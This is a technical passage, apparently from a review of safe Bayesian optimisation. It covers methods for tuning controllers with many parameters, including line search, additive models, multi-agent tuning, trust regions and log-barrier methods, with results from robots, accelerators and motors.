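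Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on path-following tasks with a seven-joint Franka arm, in simulation and on hardware. It performed considerably better than SafeOpt and its high-dimensional variants. SafeOpt can't leave the region around its seed, so the result is good evidence that backup policies help, but weaker evidence about how many gains GoSafeOpt can tune.

The word "scalable" in the paper's full title refers to the number of state variables, and GoSafeOpt doesn't remove the limits on the number of parameters. Its first stage still runs SafeOpt on a finite set of settings. For continuous parameters, the paper suggests choosing this set at random. In the worked example, random choice stops helping at about seven parameters.

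Finding a separate region also becomes harder with more parameters. A ball-shaped region of radius 0.2 fills about an eighth of a unit cube with two parameters, but only about one part in four million with ten. GoSafeOpt tests the most uncertain setting first, which spreads its trials out, but its model, like GoOSE's, can't distinguish between remote settings. Backup policies make these distant trials safe but don't reduce the number needed.

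### Keeping the number of parameters small

Engineers usually deal with the limit before the search begins, by choosing which parameters to tune. They can fix some gains at their existing values, as in the *PACSBO* experiment. They can also use the same gains for similar parts of a machine. If all four legs of a robot share one set, its 24 joint gains become six.

Another option is to calculate the gains from a few design choices. A *linear–quadratic regulator* does this with a linear model of the machine and a set of weights for tracking errors and motor effort. For the arm with 98 gains, an engineer could use one weight for position errors, one for velocities and one for effort. Only the ratios between the weights affect the gains, so the search has two parameters. The search can only reach the combinations of gains that those two parameters produce, which may not include the best one.

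Stenger and colleagues make the same point about classical controllers: their fixed structure limits the performance that tuning can achieve, and designing a good structure takes expertise. The size of the loss depends on the machine. In the quadrotor example, if the engineer fixes the damping gain $k_2$ at 2 and the overshoot may not exceed 16 centimetres, $k_1$ can't go above 4, and the aircraft first reaches its target after 1.2 seconds. If the search can also raise $k_2$ to 4, $k_1$ can go up to 16, and the aircraft first reaches its target after 0.6 seconds with the same overshoot, provided its motors can keep up.

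Extra parameters are only useful if the search has enough trials to tune them. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search in High-Dimensional Systems via Automatic Domain Selection* (2020) compared several ways to parameterise the controller of a real Furuta pendulum. One search tuned the gains directly, and another tuned the entries of the linear model from which a linear–quadratic regulator calculates the gains. With four state variables and one motor, there are four gains, while a full linear model has 20 entries. The search over the model failed to improve on the initial controller within the available trials, which the paper attributes to the high dimension. Only the search over the gains, with the paper's extensions for choosing the search range, improved the controller consistently, within about ten trials.

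This was an ordinary search that could test any setting in its range. A safe search also needs trials to expand its safe set, so it has fewer left for tuning additional parameters. Leaving out some parameters may therefore give a better controller after 50 or 100 trials, even when the best possible controller needs all of them.

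## Can the search be split into smaller problems?

An engineer can keep all the parameters and split the search into smaller problems. One approach searches along a single line through the parameter space at a time. Another models the score as a sum of terms that each depend on only a few parameters.

### Searching along one line at a time

Kirschner and colleagues call their line-search method LineBO. It repeats these steps:

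1. Take the best setting found so far and choose a direction.
2. Draw the line through that setting in that direction, up to the limits of the parameter space.
3. Run Bayesian optimisation on the line until it has found the line's best setting to within an accuracy $\epsilon$.
4. Move to that setting and start again with a new direction.

The safe version, SafeLineBO, uses SafeOpt in step 3. A line needs few grid points, so the grid is no longer a problem. In a unit cube with ten parameters, the longest line is 3.2 units long, so 300 grid points on it are at most 0.011 apart, well within the worked example's safe radius of 0.094. The expander test is also simple, because the safe part of a line is an interval and only its two ends can be expanders. In the example, certifying a line one unit long takes at least six trials, however many parameters the controller has.

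Kirschner and colleagues keep one Gaussian process for the whole space, so a trial on one line can help certify settings on the next. They note that a separate model for each line would also work. This approach would discard earlier data but could narrow the confidence bounds. In the corner argument, for example, the lower limit on the RKHS norm falls from 32 over the whole ten-parameter cube to 1.4 along one edge.

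The direction can be random, parallel to one of the axes, or an estimate of the steepest way up. Estimating the steepest direction takes extra trials close to the best setting. The group's experiments used about $2d$ trials for this estimate, so the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

### Local and global convergence

Kirschner and colleagues proved two convergence rates for LineBO with random directions and no safety constraints. The faster one applies close to an optimum, where a smooth function usually looks like the top of a rounded hill. Let $c$ be the ratio between the hill's greatest and least curvature. If the search stays on the hill, the expected gap to the top after $K$ lines is at most

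$$c\,d\,\epsilon + \left(1 - \frac{1}{c\,d}\right)^{K} \times \text{(initial gap)}.$$

The factor $d$ appears because a random direction is usually almost at right angles to the steepest one. On average, the square of its component in the steepest direction is $1/d$. With $c = 5$, halving the second term takes about 35 lines for ten parameters and 140 for forty. The first term comes from the error left on each line, which can total $50\epsilon$ with ten parameters. Each line therefore needs a more accurate search as parameters are added.

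For the squared exponential kernel, the two effects together give a regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\ln T / T}$ after $T$ trials. If we ignore the logarithm, reaching the same accuracy with ten parameters instead of two takes $5^3 = 125$ times as many trials. The covering count grows about 200-million-fold over the same range.

The global rate doesn't assume that the search starts on the right hill. A line has to pass close to the best setting by chance. Near that setting the function is roughly quadratic, so the settings within $\tau$ of the best score fill a ball whose radius is proportional to $\sqrt{\tau}$. A random line hits this ball with a probability of order $\tau^{(d_e-1)/2}$, where $d_e$ is the *effective dimension*, the number of directions along which the function varies. Turning this around, the gap after $K$ lines is of order

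$$\left(\frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)^{2/(d_e-1)} + \epsilon.$$

Cutting the first term to a tenth takes 100 times as many lines if $d_e = 5$ and about 32,000 times as many if $d_e = 10$. The number of lines needed grows exponentially with the effective dimension, not the total number of parameters. If only five combinations of a machine's 40 parameters matter, the rate for $d_e = 5$ applies, even if the engineer doesn't know which five they are.

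Both proofs assume random directions and a known bound on the RKHS norm. On hardware the group mostly used estimated uphill directions, which the theorems don't cover.

### Safe regions that line search can't reach

Running SafeOpt on each line keeps every trial safe under SafeOpt's usual assumptions, but the search may miss good settings that SafeOpt would find by searching all parameters at once. Kirschner and colleagues give the example of a U-shaped safe set, where this can happen with only two parameters.

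Suppose the safe settings form a U, with unsafe settings between the two arms. The seed is at the top of the left arm, the best setting is at the top of the right arm, and performance gets worse towards the bottom of both. SafeOpt enlarges the safe set wherever it can, including through the poor settings at the bottom, so it eventually gets up the right arm. SafeLineBO always draws its next line through the best setting found so far, which stays near the top of the left arm. A line from there towards the right arm runs into the unsafe gap, and a line down the left arm finds only worse settings, so the search stops improving even though a safe route to the best setting exists.

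This can't happen if the safe set is convex, because the straight path from any safe setting to the best one is then also safe. Nor can it happen if the settings that perform better than the seed are all safe and form a convex set. Kirschner's group thinks the limitation may be minor in practice, especially if the constraints aren't close to the optimum. That seems plausible for fine-tuning a good controller. An engineer who chose the seed only because it is gentle has less reason to expect a straight safe path.

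### Results on test functions

Kirschner and colleagues compared the safe methods on standard test functions with two, six and ten parameters, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and repeating each test 100 times. The safety constraint was a lower limit on the performance itself. SafeLineBO had clearly lower regret than SafeOpt in the two-parameter tests, and clearly lower regret than the particle-swarm version of SafeOpt in the six- and ten-parameter tests. In a separate timing test with ten parameters, restricting the search to lines made each step about ten times faster than in full Bayesian optimisation.

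The ten-parameter function was $\exp(-4\|x\|^2)$, the same smooth hill that Fiedler and colleagues later used. With a lower limit on the score, its safe set is a ball. A ball is convex, so line search can't get trapped in it, and the test gives little evidence about awkwardly shaped safe sets. The group also found that results depended strongly on the starting point.

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on the same three functions with at most 200 trials. The ranking changed, and SafeLineBO did less well than its competitors. They attribute this to having fewer trials, since the original tests ran for 400 to 1,000. Line search finishes one line before starting the next, so it progresses in steps. At one minute per flight, 1,000 trials on a quadrotor would take almost 17 hours.

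### The Swiss free-electron laser

A free-electron laser suits this method better because its trials take about a second. SwissFEL, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, accelerates electrons and sends them through rows of magnets called undulators, where they emit short X-ray pulses. Operators have to retune it often to keep the pulse energy high. Experts on the machine chose 5 to 40 parameters for Kirschner and colleagues to tune.

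In one comparison, the researchers detuned the machine, then ran LineBO and Nelder–Mead, a standard method at accelerators, twice each from the same starting point. LineBO was faster and reached a higher pulse energy. After about 600 trials, it had passed the pulse energy of the previous expert setting.

The safety constraint in these tests was mainly a lower limit on the pulse energy. Violating it would have briefly spoiled a user's measurement. The laser also has monitors for electrons that stray from the beam, which can damage equipment, but the researchers couldn't use the monitors at the time for technical reasons. The experiment shows that the search can respect a limit on a real machine, but it is weak evidence about limits that protect the hardware.

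It is also unclear whether the run with 40 parameters was a safe search. The 2019 paper reports in its conclusion that SafeLineBO handled up to 40 parameters, but the caption of its only 40-parameter plot refers to LineBO. *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL*, a conference paper by Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues, gives a fuller account. It compares the safe and unsafe versions on 24 parameters, all of them target positions for the beam. The 40-parameter run added five focusing magnets and 11 undulator gaps and reached good values after 800 trials, but the paper doesn't mention a constraint for it. Safe search on this laser is therefore well documented for 24 parameters but not for 40, though 24 is still more than in the quadrotor and pendulum experiments.

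With 24 parameters, the safe version performed better than the unsafe one. It never tested settings with very low pulse energy, so it had less space to search. The constraint and the objective were the same quantity here, so this isn't a general advantage of safety. The effective dimension may also have been well below 24. Different runs ended at quite different beam positions, which Kirschner and colleagues attribute to local optima or to parameters that hardly affect the energy.

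### Accelerators with loss limits

Tests with real loss limits followed in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022). They tuned the focusing magnets of the High Intensity Proton Accelerator, where any of 224 signals can stop the beam. For $d$ parameters, each round began with $2d$ trials in a ball of radius 0.1 around the best setting to choose a direction, followed by ten trials along that line. With 16 parameters, choosing the direction takes 32 of the 42 trials in a round.

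The line phase also had a step limit of 0.1, because the accelerator's feedback systems need time to settle after a large change. Without it, the same tuning took about 1.5 times as long. The group saw no loss of performance from the limit, although in principle it makes local optima harder to escape.

Inside the ball, the program compared 500 random points. This works because the ball's radius is close to the safe radius. In the worked example with 16 parameters, about 40 per cent of random points in a ball of radius 0.1 around the seed would be certified, but almost none in the whole cube would be.

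In the first experiment, the researchers tuned five magnets at low beam intensity. Nelder–Mead stopped the beam at trial 12 and LineBO without constraints at trial 19. The safe versions all reduced the losses to about the same low level without stopping the beam.

The second experiment used 16 magnets at full production intensity. The version with estimated uphill directions completed two runs without stopping the beam, while the version that moved along one axis at a time stopped it after 110 trials. This experiment used an older configuration, which had no safety margin and replaced the 224 constraints with their maximum. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that this made the confidence bounds wrong. The maximum of many smooth functions has a kink wherever one overtakes another, and a smooth kernel models kinks poorly. Modelling the constraints separately avoids this but takes more computation,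 about 1.5 seconds per trial compared with 0.01 seconds for the search without constraints.

In another SwissFEL run described in the same paper, the group combined 16 loss monitors into one constraint and this time observed no losses. The text gives 10 parameters for this run, but a figure caption gives 24.

Line search also makes a bad model easier to notice, because an operator can look at a plot of the predictions along the current line. In a synthetic example, Kirschner and colleagues fitted models with length scales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to the same function. The model with a length scale of 0.5 classified an unsafe setting as safe after its first trial. An expert who saw the predicted safe interval could have judged it too wide and shortened the length scale before the next trial.

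### Modelling the score as a sum

Line search changes where the program looks, but a trial still certifies only its own neighbourhood. An *additive model* extends what each trial reveals. It divides the $d$ parameters into $G$ groups and assumes that the function is a sum of one term per group,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{G} f_j\bigl(x^{(j)}\bigr), \qquad k(x,x') = \sum_{j=1}^{G} k_j\bigl(x^{(j)},x'^{(j)}\bigr),$$

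where $x^{(j)}$ holds the parameters in group $j$. Two settings with the same values in one group stay correlated even if they are far apart in all the others.

Suppose an engineer tests the seed, then a change to group 1 alone, then a change to group 2 alone. Under the model, the score with both changes follows without another trial:

$$f(\text{both}) = f(\text{change 1}) + f(\text{change 2}) - f(\text{seed}).$$

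If the measurements are noiseless, the model has no uncertainty left about the combination and can certify it at any distance from the three tests.

The maximum information gain $\gamma_T$ also grows more slowly. The kernel matrix $K_T$ is now a sum of one matrix per group, and for any two positive semidefinite matrices $A$ and $B$,

$$\det(I + A + B) \le \det(I + A)\,\det(I + B).$$

Taking logarithms shows that $\gamma_T$ is at most the sum of the groups' information gains. With groups of $p$ parameters and a squared exponential kernel, the bound on $\gamma_T$ falls from order $(\ln T)^{d+1}$ to order $\frac{d}{p}(\ln T)^{p+1}$, so the exponent depends on the group size and the total number of parameters $d$ only multiplies the bound.

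For 12 parameters split into four groups of three, the rate is $4(\ln T)^4$, compared with $(\ln T)^{13}$ without groups. If the constants are 1 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1, the grouped rate drops below the simple limit of $2.3T$ after about 15,000 trials, and the ungrouped rate does so after about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

The RKHS norm shrinks as well. The corner argument gives a norm of at least 64 with 12 parameters, but 2.8 if the four groups share the prior variance equally, the same as for a single function of three parameters. By the covering calculation, searching all twelve parameters together takes at least 1.5 trillion trials, while four separate three-parameter problems take about 1,120 in total.

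### When gains in different groups interact

The formula for $f(\text{both})$ is wrong if the two groups interact, and the model's uncertainty estimates cannot account for this possibility. The idealised quadrotor with a wall 20 centimetres beyond its target shows the danger. The first row of the table is its safe seed.

| $k_1$ | $k_2$ | True overshoot | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 cm | tested |
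| 3 | 2 | 11 cm | tested |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 cm | tested |
| 3 | 1.5 | 22 cm | 14 cm |

An additive model with one gain per group certifies the last setting, and the aircraft hits the wall.

A larger $\beta$ gives little protection. With a noise standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the model's uncertainty about the untested setting is at most about 1.7 centimetres, the combined noise of the three tests. Even with $\beta = 3$, the upper bound is 19 centimetres, so the setting still passes. The safety theorem doesn't help either. A sum of one-gain terms can't represent a function with an interaction, so no value of the norm bound $B$ is large enough.

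The groups therefore have to include every interaction that matters for safety. With 12 parameters there are 66 pairs, and four groups of three cover only 12 of them. The engineer has to be confident that the other 54 interactions are negligible. This matters more for the constraints than for performance, where a missing interaction only makes the search somewhat less efficient.

Engineers usually choose groups based on their knowledge of the machine. Duivenvoorden and colleagues, for instance, separated vertical from horizontal gains, which is reasonable for gentle flight. Gains that act on the same joint or in the same feedback loop belong together. Groups can also overlap, so that an elbow's gains appear in one group with the shoulder's and in another with the wrist's.

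An engineer could test for interactions too. For an additive function, the difference

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{change 1}) - f(\text{change 2}) + f(\text{seed})$$

is zero. Checking the 54 pairs would take 67 trials: the seed, 12 single changes and 54 double ones. But those trials have to be safe, which restricts them to small changes, and interactions between small changes are hard to see. If the quadrotor's engineer changes each gain by only 0.1, the interaction adds about 0.1 centimetres of overshoot, far less than the noise. At the larger changes in the table it adds 8 centimetres. The test works best where the search can't yet go.

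### SafeCtrlBO

SafeCtrlBO, the method proposed by Wang and colleagues, avoids choosing groups by including all of them. They present it as the first use of additive kernels in safe Bayesian optimisation, although Duivenvoorden's quadrotor search had used one in 2017. Each parameter $i$ has its own one-dimensional kernel $z_i$, with its own length scale. The kernel of order $n$ sums the products of these over every choice of $n$ parameters:

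$$k_n(x,x') = \sum_{i_1 < \dots < i_n} z_{i_1} z_{i_2} \cdots z_{i_n}.$$

Order 1 has one term for each parameter, order 2 has one term for each pair, and so on. With six parameters, the six orders contain 63 terms.

A model that includes all orders can represent any interaction, so it avoids the quadrotor's false certificate, but it loses much of the benefit of a sum. If all 63 terms have the same variance, two thirds of the total variance comes from interactions of three or more parameters. The model still keeps some long-range information. Two settings that differ greatly in one parameter and agree in the other five have a correlation of 0.49, compared with almost zero under an ordinary kernel. If they differ greatly in three parameters, the correlation is 0.11.

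The theory behind SafeCtrlBO is weaker than its description suggests. Wang and colleagues use an information gain that grows linearly with the number of parameters, but they argue for this only with the first-order terms. The sixth-order term is an ordinary six-parameter kernel, so a kernel that includes it can't have a lower information gain than that kernel alone. Their bound on the number of expansion trials is also exponential:

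$$t^* \ge C\left(\frac{\beta\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

With $C = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, six parameters give 14 billion trials.

The search has two stages, as in StageOpt. In the first, it tests the most uncertain setting on the boundary of the safe set, where a lower bound equals its threshold. This boundary rule replaces the expander test and, with six parameters, cut computing time per trial from about 48 seconds to 28. The supporting proof assumes an ordinary kernel, noiseless measurements and trials clustered around the seed. In simulations with an ordinary kernel, the rule did no worse than the swarm methods.

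On the three test functions, none of the safe methods broke a constraint in 100 runs, and SafeCtrlBO had competitive regret. DuMBO, an additive method without safety constraints, had the lowest regret on all three, but it broke the safety limit in 7 per cent of its trials with two parameters, 19 per cent with six and 63 per cent with ten. These figures show how much an unconstrained method can rely on unsafe trials, but they don't isolate the effect of dimension, because the functions and limits also differ.

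For the hardware test, Wang and colleagues tuned an electric motor's three controllers, one for speed and two for current. Each has two gains, and the controllers affect each other, so the search had to tune all six gains together. The performance score rewarded fast settling and penalised overshoot and steady-state error. Two further constraints limited the steady-state error and the size of the control signal. Each method had five runs of 100 trials.

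| Method | Best score | Threshold violations in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Initial controller | 11.7 | – |
| Swarm SafeOpt | 21.4 | 39 |
| Swarm StageOpt | 23.7 | 61 |
| SafeLineBO, three versions | 12.2 to 14.7 | 1 to 5 (performance threshold only) |
| SafeCtrlBO | 28.8 | 39 |

SafeCtrlBO's best controller reduced the overshoot from 11.8 to 1.0 radians per second and settled slightly faster than the initial controller. The comparison with SafeLineBO is limited because the implementation could treat only the performance score as a constraint, and because 100 trials are few for a method that searches one line at a time.

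SafeCtrlBO broke a threshold in about 8 per cent of its trials, far more than a safety guarantee should allow. Most violations were of the performance threshold, and a smaller number were of the limit on steady-state error. Wang and colleagues regard both as soft limits, and SafeCtrlBO never broke the limit on the control signal, which protects the motor. They accepted the risk of violations to save trials, and suggest stricter settings for machines such as drones. SafeCtrlBO had as many violations as the swarm version of SafeOpt, so this experiment supports the claim that it finds better controllers in a given number of trials, but not that it is safer.

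Computation limits how many parameters the approach can handle. A model with 100 parameters would have 100 orders of interaction. Wang and colleagues suggest selecting a few useful orders instead of summing them all, but that brings back the problem of deciding which interactions to leave out.

### Sharing the tuning among several agents

Some machines already consist of separate parts. In a column of trucks that drive close together, each truck has its own controller, but the safety of the column depends on all of them. In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025), each agent runs its own safe search and shares the settings it used only with its neighbours. If each agent has one gain to tune, an agent with two neighbours models three parameters, however long the column is. With ten grid points per axis, its grid has 1,000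 points, compared with 100 million for a joint model of eight agents.

All agents receive the same overall score after each trial, and it also depends on distant agents whose settings they can't see. The same visible settings can therefore give different scores on different trials. Tokmak's group handles this by adding the trial number to each agent's model as an extra input. The kernel multiplies a term for the gains by a term for time:

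$$k\bigl((a,t),(a',t')\bigr) = k_S(a,a')\,k_T(t,t').$$

The time term allows the sharpest changes halfway through the search. All agents search cautiously at first, then more widely, and converge on good settings towards the end. Each agent predicts only one trial ahead, so time doesn't enlarge its grid.

In a synthetic example with eight agents and 50 trials, this method improved the score the most and stayed safe. It did worse without the time input or without communication between neighbours. When every agent modelled all eight, the grid had to be so coarse that the search failed to explore. In a second simulation, four trucks followed a leader at a target distance of 100 metres. The search tuned one gain per truck over 50 trials and improved the score without a violation.

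Tokmak and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and don't prove that the whole system stays safe. Each agent certifies a combination of its own and its neighbours' gains but normally applies only its own, so the system may test a combination that no agent has certified. To reduce this problem, the agents take turns as the "expert", whose neighbours adopt the values it chose for them. Agents further away still choose their own values in the same trial. If two distant agents each make a change that is safe alone, as with the quadrotor's two gains, neither agent's model includes the interaction between the changes, and the time input can reflect it only after the trial.

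## Does local search avoid the problem?

SafeOpt searches for the best setting in the whole region it can safely reach. Local search instead starts from a controller that already works, improves it in small steps, and stops when no nearby setting is better. Unlike line search, the methods in this section search all parameters at once in a small region around the current setting.

### Why a slope needs so few trials

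Close to the current setting $x$, a smooth function is almost a plane:

$$f(x+s) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top s.$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ has $d$ components, one slope for each parameter, so finding it along with $f(x)$ means solving for $d+1$ unknowns. Each trial gives one equation, so $d+1$ noiseless trials are enough to find the direction of steepest increase. Modelling the curvature as well adds $d(d+1)/2$ unknowns. Both counts are much smaller than the one from the covering calculation, which grows exponentially with $d$.

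| Parameters | Trials for the slope | Slope and curvature | Covering the cube (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 7 billion |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | $10^{142}$ |

Moderate noise doesn't prevent this. In the worked example with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the best distance for measuring a slope is about 0.43 length scales, just inside the safe radius of a trial that scored 1. One trial at the current setting and one at that distance along each axis remove more than 80 per cent of the model's variance about the gradient, however many parameters there are. With ten or more parameters, the estimated uphill direction is typically about 25 degrees off the true one, which is accurate enough to take a step.

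Estimating the whole gradient to a fixed accuracy takes more trials. The errors in the $d$ slopes add up, so each slope has to be measured about $d$ times as often to keep the total error constant. The number of trials then grows like $d^2$, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

### Trust regions

A trust region is a small box around the best setting found so far. The search stays inside the box and adapts its size. TuRBO (Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) brought this idea to high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation, and *Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson and Poloczek, 2020) extended it to constraints with a method called SCBO.

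1. Fit one Gaussian process to the performance and one to each constraint.
2. Scatter candidate settings inside the box.
3. Draw one random function from each model and read off its values at the candidates. This is called Thompson sampling.
4. Among the candidates whose drawn values satisfy every constraint, test the one with the best drawn performance. If there are none, test the one with the smallest total violation.
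5. Double the side of the box after a set number of improvements and halve it after a set number of failures. If the box gets too small, start a new one.

A setting with a 30 per cent chance of satisfying its constraint passes step 4 in 30 per cent of draws, so SCBO will test settings that a safe search would rule out. The centre of the box can also be unsafe, because SCBO uses the least bad setting as the centre until it finds an acceptable one.

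Eriksson and Poloczek tested SCBO on problems with 3 to 124 parameters. The largest was a vehicle design problem with 68 constraints, and another was a trajectory planning problem with 60 parameters and 15 constraints. SCBO clearly beat the other methods on the large problems they describe. But these were noiseless calculations on a computer, and each run began with points spread over the whole space. In a ten-parameter test, a random setting had a 0.0022 per cent chance of satisfying both constraints. With ten initial points, the chance that at least one was acceptable was about 0.02 per cent, so on a real machine the search would almost certainly have started with ten failures.

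Starting with a small box around a safe seed wouldn't avoid the problem. In the worked example with ten parameters, a box of side 0.2 fills only a ten-millionth of the cube, but its corners are still 0.32 from the centre, over three times the safe radius. The certified ball fills only 0.14 per cent of the box.

Constraints can also stall the search. *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes how this can happen near a curved boundary, where the settings that would improve performance violate a constraint and the acceptable ones nearby are no better than the current one. SCBO counts both outcomes as failures and shrinks the box. On a truss design task, the first restart came at about the time progress levelled off, which supports this explanation. The paper doesn't claim that SCBO can never recover.

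Without safety constraints, local methods can handle even more parameters. In *Enhancing Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization via Newton Methods*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) fit a quadratic model inside each trust region, using slopes and curvatures from a Gaussian process, and report good results with up to 300 parameters. A large number of parameters therefore doesn't by itself prevent Bayesian optimisation from working if the search is local and allowed to try unsafe settings.

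### Staying where the model is confident

Fröhlich and colleagues limit the search by the model's uncertainty instead of a box. Their cautious method tests a setting only if

$$\sigma_n(x) \le \gamma\,\sigma_f,$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the prior standard deviation and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the search may go. After one nearly noiseless trial with a squared exponential kernel, this allows every setting within

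$$r_0 = \ell\sqrt{-\ln(1-\gamma^2)}$$

of it. The region grows as trials accumulate. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value used on the real pendulum, the radius is 0.54 length scales. With $\gamma = 0.447$ it is 0.47, exactly the safe radius in the worked example.

For a trial that scores 1, the cautious method and SafeOpt can therefore allow the same region. The regions differ when the trial scores less, because the variance formula, which sets the cautious radius, contains no scores. If a trial clears the threshold by only 0.2, SafeOpt's radius falls to 0.10 length scales, but the cautious radius is still 0.54. Under the model, a setting at the edge of the cautious region then has a 36 per cent chance of being unsafe. The cautious method would even allow trials around a setting that had just failed.

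Fröhlich and colleagues distinguish caution from safety in SafeOpt's sense. They estimate that, in the worst case, a new trial scores $r_0 L$ less than its nearest tested neighbour, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. But they estimate $L$ from the model's own mean, and they acknowledge that an underestimate invalidates the bound. They also re-estimate the length scale after every trial, which a search with a safety guarantee can't do freely.

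The restriction helped in their tests. On random functions with a start close to the optimum, it made no real difference with two parameters. With five, ordinary Bayesian optimisation spent about 100 trials exploring before it concentrated near the optimum, while the cautious search moved towards higher values from the beginning. On the simulated basketball throw with 112 parameters, the cautious method was the only one whose average reward rose steadily during the search, and it did so at every exploration setting tried, although TuRBO ended with a slightly better throw. Computation wasn't an obstacle, since the cautious method took about half a second to choose each trial.

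The pendulum experiment suggests that caution helps on hardware. The researchers left TuRBO out because its early trials were too unpredictable. They also tried CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary search, with a wide search distribution. The pendulum often became unstable and came close to damaging the system, so they narrowed the distribution for the full comparison. The cautious search clearly outperformed this narrower version of CMA-ES, both during the search and at the end.

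### Following the modelled slope

A Gaussian process also gives a probability distribution for its own gradient, because its slopes are Gaussian too. *Local policy search with Bayesian optimization* (Müller, von Rohr and Trimpe, 2021) introduces GIBO, a method that uses this distribution. GIBO runs the trials that most reduce the total variance of the $d$ slopes at the current setting, takes a step uphill, and repeats. It can plan these trials without waiting for their scores.

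GIBO did better than standard Bayesian optimisation on random functions with up to 36 parameters, except in the four-parameter case, with 300 noisy trials per run. Müller and colleagues increased the length scales as they added parameters to keep the problems comparably difficult, so the test doesn't show what happens when parameters are added and the function stays as rough as before. GIBO also tuned simulated controllers with 4, 16 and 36 parameters, and reached good rewards in fewer trials than a method that estimates slopes from random changes to the parameters.

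GIBO has no safety constraints, and the most informative trials for estimating a slope aren't always safe. In the worked example, they lie 0.43 length scales from the current controller. If that controller clears the threshold by 0.5 instead of 1, the safe radius is only 0.25 length scales, and a trial at 0.43 has about a 14 per cent chance of failing. *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (2024) introduces a later variant, HCI-GIBO, which changes the controller only when the model gives a high probability that the change is an improvement. This guards against changes that make the controller worse, but the trials between changes can still be unsafe.

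BayeSQP (Brunzema and Trimpe, 2025) does take constraints into account. It adapts sequential quadratic programming, a classical method that repeatedly solves a simple local approximation of a hard problem. BayeSQP uses Gaussian processes, fitted to ordinary trials, to estimate the values, slopes and curvatures of the performance and the constraints. It then solves a local problem that includes the uncertainty in these estimates to find a direction that is likely to be an improvement. It picks a point along that direction by constrained Thompson sampling, as in SCBO, so an unlucky draw can still lead it to test an unsafe setting on the machine. Brunzema and Trimpe report better results than competing methods in "specific high-dimensional settings".

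### Log barriers

Log-barrier methods come closest to what a safe search needs. They follow slopes too, but they guarantee that every trial is safe with high probability. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search*, proposed an early version, and Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, improved it for smooth functions. The newer method, LB-SGD, climbs the function

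$$B(x) = f(x) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{q} \ln g_i(x),$$

where the $g_i$ are the safety functions, which have to stay above zero. As a margin $g_i(x)$ shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls to minus infinity, so the slope of $B$ pushes the search back from the boundary. The number $\eta$ sets how hard it pushes. If performance rises exactly as fast as the margin falls, the search settles where the margin equals $\eta$.

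The penalty alone can't prevent an accident, because a long enough step would jump straight over the boundary. LB-SGD therefore limits the length of each step to

$$\min_i \frac{g_i(x)}{2|\theta_i| + \sqrt{g_i(x)\,M_i}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the slope of $g_i$ in the direction of the step and $M_i$ limits how quickly that slope can change. A step of this length uses up at most half of any margin. With noisy measurements, the program puts in a lower confidence bound for the margin and an upper one for the slope. It estimates the slopes from trials on a small sphere around the current setting, and a similar formula keeps that sphere inside the constraints.

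LB-SGD needs no kernel, no Gaussian process and no RKHS norm. It needs these assumptions instead:

- the starting controller satisfies every constraint with some margin;
- the engineer knows upper limits on the slopes and curvatures;
- the noise is light-tailed and of known size;
- close to the boundary, there is always a direction that leads away from all the nearby constraints at once.

Usmanova and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, LB-SGD gets within $\epsilon$ of a stationary point (a setting that no small safe change improves) after on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^7$ trials. Going from two parameters to ten multiplies this bound by 25. The number of steps is of order $1/\epsilon^3$ and doesn't depend on $d$, so the $d^2$ comes from measuring the slopes.

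The dependence on accuracy is much worse, since halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 128. Usmanova and colleagues estimate that not knowing the constraints in advance adds a factor of about $1/\epsilon^3$ in the convex case, which is 1,000 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Close to the boundary, a small error in the margin changes the penalty a lot, so the search has to repeat its measurements many times.

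The $d^2$ growth also assumes that the limits on slope and curvature stay the same as parameters are added. For random functions from the worked example's model, the typical steepest slope grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so the steps get shorter and the actual growth is faster than $d^2$. The proof guarantees a margin of at least $c\eta$ during the search, where $c$ shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. Even under favourable assumptions, $c$ is about 0.02 for one constraint and $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for four. The number of trials per step in the proof grows like $1/c^4$.

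In practice, LB-SGD needs far fewer trials than this. Usmanova and colleagues compared it with SafeOpt and line search on simulated problems with two to four parameters, using the swarm version of SafeOpt for problems with more than two. In a four-parameter problem with eight constraints, LB-SGD took two measurements per step and needed noticeably fewer trials than either of the other methods. The run took 0.8 seconds of computing, compared with 41 seconds for line search and 213 for swarm SafeOpt. On a second problem with four parameters, LB-SGD did about as well as line search. They also report that it solved higher-dimensional problems on which line search did poorly. However, the noise in the first problem was only 0.001, and they describe the method as very sensitive to noise.

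The table compares how the local methods treat safety during the search.

| Method | What limits the next trial | Safety during the search |
|---|---|---|
| TuRBO | A box that adapts to progress | Ignored |
| GIBO | Usefulness for estimating the slope | Ignored |
| SCBO | A box and randomly drawn constraint values | Unsafe trials allowed |
| BayeSQP | A likely direction of improvement and drawn constraint values | Unsafe trials allowed |
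| Cautious Bayesian optimisation | The model's uncertainty | Cautious, no guarantee |
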